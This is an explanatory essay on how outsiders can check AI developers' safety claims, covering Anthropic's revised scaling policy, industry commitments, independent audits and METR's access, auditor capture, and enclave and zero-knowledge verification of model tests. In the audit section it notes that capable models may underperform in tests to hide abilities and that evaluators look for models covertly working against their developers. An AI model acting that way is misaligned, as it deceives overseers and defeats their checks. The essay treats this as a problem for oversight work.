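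Critics focused on how firm the promise had seemed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and notes that the policy had always included a warning that it might be revised. He also concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had presented it as the explicit commitment he could hold Anthropic to, in contrast to vaguer assurances.

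The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version of the policy as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. The record of changes offers some support for this. In May 2025, the month it activated its third safety level, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, narrowing that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

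Williams and Freund also disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that retains a written promise it won't keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect.

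### What a revocable promise was evidence of

The dictation example also shows how an option to withdraw can weaken a promise. Suppose a supplier can withdraw the testing clause at any time, at a cost of $3 million in bad publicity. The careless firm now signs, wins its $10 million of extra business, and withdraws as soon as a version fails the test. If hospitals are slow to change suppliers, it ends up $7 million ahead, and outsiders can no longer use its signature to tell it from the careful firm. If withdrawing cost $12 million, the careless firm would still refuse to sign. Outsiders judging a promise therefore need to estimate what it would cost the company to withdraw it.

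Because the policy was voluntary, not keeping the promise mainly hurt Anthropic's reputation. Some people who had relied on the promise lost trust in the company. Anthropic evidently preferred that to keeping a promise that might one day require it to stop its work.

Withdrawing the promise doesn't by itself prove that Anthropic made it in bad faith, because a careful firm whose costs had risen to $12 million would also pay $3 million to escape them. The withdrawal is consistent with both Anthropic's explanation, which fits the careful firm, and its critics' harshest reading, which fits the careless one.

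The promise was reasonable evidence that Anthropic would build safeguards within its means. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Outsiders can test whether these work in its released models. The promise was much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop while competitors carried on, though many people took it to mean that.

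Anthropic's employees reportedly described the policy as binding when the company could revoke it, and this counts against Anthropic more than the revision does. Competition can explain the revision, but not why staff described the policy that way. Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness requires a company to correct such an impression, and Karnofsky admits that Anthropic helped create it.

### Counting the promises companies keep

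Outsiders can also check how many of their promises companies keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies against a rubric based on the commitments they made under a 2023 White House initiative. The scores depend on public information showing that each company did what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

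These percentages reflect both how many promises a company has kept and how much of its conduct it has made public. A company that carries out a promise and publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that did nothing. The researchers say it remains highly uncertain what companies have done. Many commitments were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor companies or keep the public informed. Apple's 13% is therefore poor evidence that it broke most of its promises. OpenAI's 83% is better evidence that it did many of the things it promised, though readers can infer little from it about how well the company did them.

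Some companies also assess themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its scaling policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these shortfalls had little effect on the safety of its models, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls voluntarily, but it also wrote the policy, judged how serious its own breaches were and relaxed the testing requirement.

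More precise goals are easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February with a target date of 1 January 2027, of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September. An inspector with access to both sets of findings could check that claim. For now, though, Anthropic has graded its own work, and it can set goals it already expects to meet. It wrote at the start that it had "moderate confidence" in reaching this one.

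### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

- controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
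- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

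Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatures alone don't justify that confidence. Signing required little of the companies, and all six did it, so an outsider can't use it to tell them apart. Anthropic and xAI both signed, for example, though Anthropic did much better on the Transparency Index.

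The companies' next actions could be more informative. The accord is more specific than many of the 2023 commitments, and outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is and who sits on the board committee. A company that published its auditor's criticisms would take a risk that a careless competitor would want to avoid.

### Which costs outsiders could see

Giving something up is usually better evidence than signing a pledge, but outsiders need to know what the company lost and whether it had a choice. The loss was unusually visible in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the government's use of AI. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that other firms stop doing business with Anthropic, and the company said it would fight this in court. *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon is a test of U.S. credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports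 that several defence contractors had already begun moving to other AI suppliers. A company that cared less about its limits would probably have given way, so this is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic cared about them, though not evidence about how carefully it tests its models.

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders could see that the model wasn't on general sale, but not how much money the company gave up. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The sacrifice was also fairly short, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards.

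Some restraint is involuntary. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. If so, the limited release is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done on its own. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are also weak evidence of caution, because they followed incidents involving its own models that would have given even a careless company strong reasons to stop.

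Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November 2026. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had moved the start of pre-training, the first large stage of building its next model, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, but Anthropic was under pressure. It had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

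Anthropic likely lost six weeks of progress and the work those employees would otherwise have done. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so if Anthropic led a competitor by three months, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly".

Yet Anthropic's shares rose 8% that day, less than two weeks after the company joined the stock market, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. In Spence's model, the careful firm pays 4 and still gains overall because others believe it. Investors may have valued the gain in trust more than the lost weeks, or they may have been reacting to something else. Outsiders would need to know whether a careless company's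 shares would have risen just as much after the same announcement.

A careless company could probably have made much the same announcement. Outsiders can't see when a developer starts training a model or when it had planned to, so a company that was late for technical reasons could present the delay as caution. The stock market listing gives some protection, since investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its plans. But they would first have to discover the deception, and a lawsuit would come long after the announcement.

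Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be better evidence than the original delay if competitors had released stronger models in the meantime, because Anthropic would be giving up more. Someone would still have to confirm that training had stopped. The outside evaluators Anthropic has pledged to host could do this if it let them see the training records.

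## Independent audits and evaluations

The hospital's purchasing manager can read a supplier's promises and published tests, but she can't open its internal records or question its staff. An auditor can do both if the supplier agrees. The manager then has to decide how far to rely on an auditor whose evidence she hasn't seen and whom the supplier probably chose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what audits of the leading AI developers should look like. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The 2026 paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Several of its more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including Apollo Research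 and the nonprofit METR, and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to read their case critically, though they also discuss at length how audits go wrong.

### Why disclosure alone is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose more, but don't think outsiders can judge how far to trust a developer from disclosure alone. Many of the relevant details are rightly confidential, and others mean little to non-experts. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own work. The group cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which it blames partly on too much self-certification by the manufacturer.

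They expect public information to become less useful over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only inside the company, where no customer can test them, and may publish less to avoid helping criminals. As systems become more complicated, their outputs will reveal less about how they work. More capable models may also underperform in tests, which would hide what they can do.

Outside testers have already proved useful. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

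### From scope to reader

Suppose the dictation company agrees to an audit. Companies usually have the most say over what an audit covers, so this one might include the version it sells to large hospitals, which it tests thoroughly, and leave out the cheaper one it sells to clinics. The auditor's report could be entirely accurate and still mislead a clinic that relied on it.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part that doesn't represent it. The same error can happen in other ways. The company might change its settings after the audit, perhaps by relaxing the filter that flags doubtful doses. It might connect its transcription system to software that orders drugs, which could be dangerous even if each product is safe on its own. Or the auditor might examine the secure website where doctors log in but not the poorly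 guarded server that stores the recordings.

The group therefore argues that audits should together cover the whole organisation. Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and how the company makes decisions about safety. A company that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about. An auditor who knows who wrote an internal safety document, and what they stood to gain, can better judge how far to believe it. The risks to cover are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A single audit can be narrower, as long as the auditor explains how its subject relates to the rest of the company.

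The company also largely decides how much access auditors get. At the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier models could see only what ordinary users saw. The dictation company could hand over the test logs for its three best releases, and the auditor might never learn that the other logs were less complete. An auditor who picked the releases at random would avoid this. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds something without adequate reason, as standards for financial auditors provide.

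The auditor has more control over the testing itself, but a company that can watch the tests can learn which recordings the auditor uses and tune its next version to them. The time available also limits what the auditor can claim. An auditor who finds no wrong doses in three weeks can report that result, but not that the system gets doses right.

The auditor then normally shows the findings to the company, which can correct factual mistakes and may repair faults before the report is published. Patients benefit from the repairs, but the final report may then show no serious faults at a company that had them a month earlier. Unless the auditor lists what the company had to fix, the manager learns little about how the company behaves when it isn't expecting an audit.

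The contract determines who controls publication. A company that can block publication will release the reports it likes. Redactions are hard to judge, because a reader can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the reason for the auditor's doubts.

Even a full and honest report can mislead a reader who expects too much of it. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim less than that.

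### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and sees some internal documents | The company's statements are broadly true | Achievable, with early examples |
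| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least. Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years. Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any process or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
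| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or has broken well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might also report repeating the company's own tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. These checks would expose sloppiness and selective reporting, but a determined company could still hide an entire system.

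The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. The group thinks governments may one day need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but in January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An AAL-3 auditor must track enough of a company's computing to rule out large secret training runs, which is technically hard, and AAL-4 depends on hardware and cryptographic checks that still need research. The dates in the table assume that large investments begin soon. For now, the group recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

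A level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. If a supplier advertises "an AAL-2 audit" without mentioning the result, the manager learns how thorough the audit was but not what the auditor found.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, and its access varied widely. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR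 approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR ran a deeper review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but said this number was also very uncertain.

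Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate using Anthropic's own index of test scores was higher, at 1.9 times, because inside access let METR include models that the public hadn't seen.

METR also discounted some of what insiders told it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic had itself relied on a staff survey when it assessed Opus 4.6.

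Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

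METR remained uncertain on some points even after seeing the evidence. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Outsiders therefore can't examine the reasoning behind a conclusion that METR itself was unsure of.

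Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. Readers can't check whether the details are that useful.

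METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out, so METR's agreement about the low risk is somewhat more believable.

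Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. The autumn review had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and months of work, but it concerned the speed of research and gives no information about how well Anthropic protects customers' data.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge. McCandlish describes METR's review of research speed as separate from it.

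Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

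METR's arrangement is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that the team's six members have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic ultimately gave up any veto over METR's findings, though it can still demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted content.

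Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. A favourable report from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR even if both did equally good work, because outsiders might never see an unfavourable report from SecureBio.

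Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticise the scheme. He argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of documents to read and will miss things. He would still rather have them there than not. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily.

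OpenAI's scheme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it can set its own priorities.
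- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had cut a safety test short, and no record of this existed, the public would hear about it only if OpenAI agreed. Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

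thezvi welcomes the four projects but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's pledge. They are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but they are right that these terms fall well short of an employee's access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which is easier to accept because the accord asked only for an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

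### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Economists have measured what happens when factories hire their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's regulator, covering all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions.

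They randomly selected half the plants in each region and changed four things there:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated some of the auditor's readings without warning. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
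4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judging by the repeat visits.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Audits usually cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

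Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely plants' readings vary. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases and would now find out about them.

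Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The conflict of interest they studied probably does exist in AI, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please a software company as a dye factory. The four changes they tested are harder to copy. A second team can remeasure a chimney two weeks later, and could rerun tests on the same version of a model, but it can't easily repeat a confidential interview or a judgement about how managers treat dissent. Random assignment also needs a large pool of capable auditors, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The experiment can't show which of the changes matters most, because the researchers introduced them together.

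Gujarat's central fund also wouldn't stop AI evaluators from depending on developers for access to the next model. An evaluator who fears losing that access has a motive to soften a report, whoever pays for it.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much such pressure weakens the evidence from a clean report. Suppose the manager thinks a supplier is as likely to be sound as unsound. Suppose also that an independent auditor passes 95% of sound firms and 20% of unsound ones, while a captured auditor, one that has come to serve the firms it audits, passes the same share of sound firms but 70% of unsound ones.

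| Auditor | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability the firm is sound after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |
| **Captured** | About 1.4 | 58% | 14% |

The two auditors may issue identical certificates, but the captured auditor's certificate leaves the manager's estimate close to 50%. A fail from either auditor is still strong evidence against the firm, because even the captured auditor seldom fails a sound firm.

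A pass can be weaker evidence when the audited firm controls publication, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an unsound firm privately commissions three audits, each with an independent 20% chance of a pass, and publishes only a favourable one. It has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. A sound firm that did the same would almost certainly get one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 2. The manager should therefore ask whether the supplier has commissioned audits it hasn't published.

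### Making audits a legal duty

Gujarat's audits were already compulsory before the experiment, and the state could close a plant that failed to submit one. Audit teams had to meet technical standards, renew their certification every two years and take on no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. The audit reports were still unreliable, because the plants chose and paid the auditors and the regulator hardly checked their work.

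California's laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a framework for verifying independent auditors, which could help the manager avoid an unqualified one. But audits remain optional there, so a company that expects bad findings can choose not to commission one. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, resembles those of California and New York. Where a law makes audits compulsory, experience in Gujarat suggests first checking who selects and pays the auditor, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the work.

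### Objections to auditing

Brundage and colleagues estimate very loosely that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford this, but a small dictation company might struggle to pay for even an AAL-1 audit. It could instead build on an already audited model, and hospitals could share one audit of that model rather than each paying for their own. Delay may matter more than money to the largest developers. One that submits to audits while its competitors don't may fall behind, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want all of them to take part.

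Auditors can also leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an even more attractive target.

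Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. AI auditors can work at the company's offices on secured computers and divide the work so that few people see the most sensitive material. But a company that monitors the auditor's computer may see which tests the auditor plans to run.

Audit findings go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks by the group's own account. The group wants auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring would track the settings that change fastest, auditors would carry out a new review after a release or a serious incident, and they would examine slower-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. At the end of 2025, most assessments still covered only a single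 point in time. The manager can at least ask which version the auditor tested and whether her doctors are using that version.

Stopping audits from turning into box-ticking is harder. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and search for unexpected weaknesses, as hackers do when companies hire them to test their security. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the trouble starts earlier, because developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. On this view, an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its entire safety policy while the main danger went unexamined.

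Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the risks directly and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and more easily spot an evaluator that was too friendly to its host. She concedes that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. Six weeks after her essay appeared, her colleagues published their findings on Anthropic but left out most of their best evidence.

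## Technical proof of claims about models and computing

METR's reviewers at Anthropic saw evidence they couldn't publish, so readers had to trust METR. For some narrower claims, outsiders don't have to trust either the company or an auditor with access to its secrets. Cryptography and specially designed chips can let a company prove that it ran a particular program on a particular model and got a particular result, without revealing the model.

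### One test, checked from outside

Suppose the dictation company claims that version 8 of its system gets at most five of 2,000 doses wrong, and hospital pharmacists have recorded the doses to test this. The company won't give the pharmacists its model because a competitor could copy it. The pharmacists won't give the company their recordings because it could train the next version on them.

The company starts by publishing a hash of the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers, set by training, that determine its output. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the company to one set of weights without revealing them. The pharmacists publish hashes of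 their recordings and scoring program in the same way.

The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can recognise a genuine enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.

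The procedure below follows a design by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*:

1. The enclave loads a published program and creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt files with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts them.
2. The chip signs a report containing the public key and a hash of the program. The company and the pharmacists both check this report before they send anything.
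3. The company sends its encrypted weights, and the pharmacists send their encrypted recordings and scoring program.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the total, which is four wrong doses out of 2,000.
5. The chip signs an attestation that links this result to the hashes of the model, the recordings and both programs. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

A technician at the hospital can now check the claim without seeing the model or the recordings. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the model's hash against the company's commitment, and the other hashes against the published ones. Anyone sending data to an enclave should also make sure the report is new. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), they can do this by sending a random number that the chip must include in what it signs.

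A matching hash shows that the enclave ran the published program, but somebody still has to read that program to see what it does. Trask and colleagues want its developers to publish source code that compiles to an identical file, and so an identical hash, no matter who compiles it. The technician can leave the reading and compiling to experts, and one honest expert who finds a mismatch can expose a substituted program.

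The company may also want to hide the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the pharmacists' recordings out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues' software lets a company hide parts of its code only if those parts use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### Enclaves in practice

Trask and colleagues ran a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model from Google DeepMind, using unpublished safety questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, had used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five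 rows of test data in an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British government's institute.

The guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and that users must also trust the manufacturer's secret low-level software. The claim about collusion may be too reassuring if the company being tested owns the computers. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that hardware security experts generally think someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. In the Gemini trial, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. Someone who distrusts a company would be better off with a test in another firm's data centre.

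Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers, so that outsiders can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those chips could expose the model and the test questions.

Their own prototype was slow. It ran an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used didn't support GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. It produced about two tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. In the prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They cost $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, so using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the price by about 22, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

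Newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, which slow a model down much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in output on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss on the later B200 chips of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if people think enclaves slow models down only a little. These percentages exclude the work of preparing a test and getting both sides to agree on it.

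Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave. Their design can attest that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly and the original 59%, though other settings also differed. A hospital should check that the attested hash belongs to the version its doctors will use.

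### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its security comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how a developer could use one to prove a model's test result:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's average error, and which results are acceptable.
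2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor send the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

The auditor can check the proof far faster than the developer can produce it. The developer represents the numbers at each stage of the calculation as a curve, and the auditor checks relations between the curves at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a random point. More complicated curves can cross more often, but there are so many possible points that a wrong calculation still has almost no chance of passing.

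Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These figures are for a text of 512 tokens, well under two pages. The researchers timed separate parts of the calculation on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but a developer has to do this only once per model.

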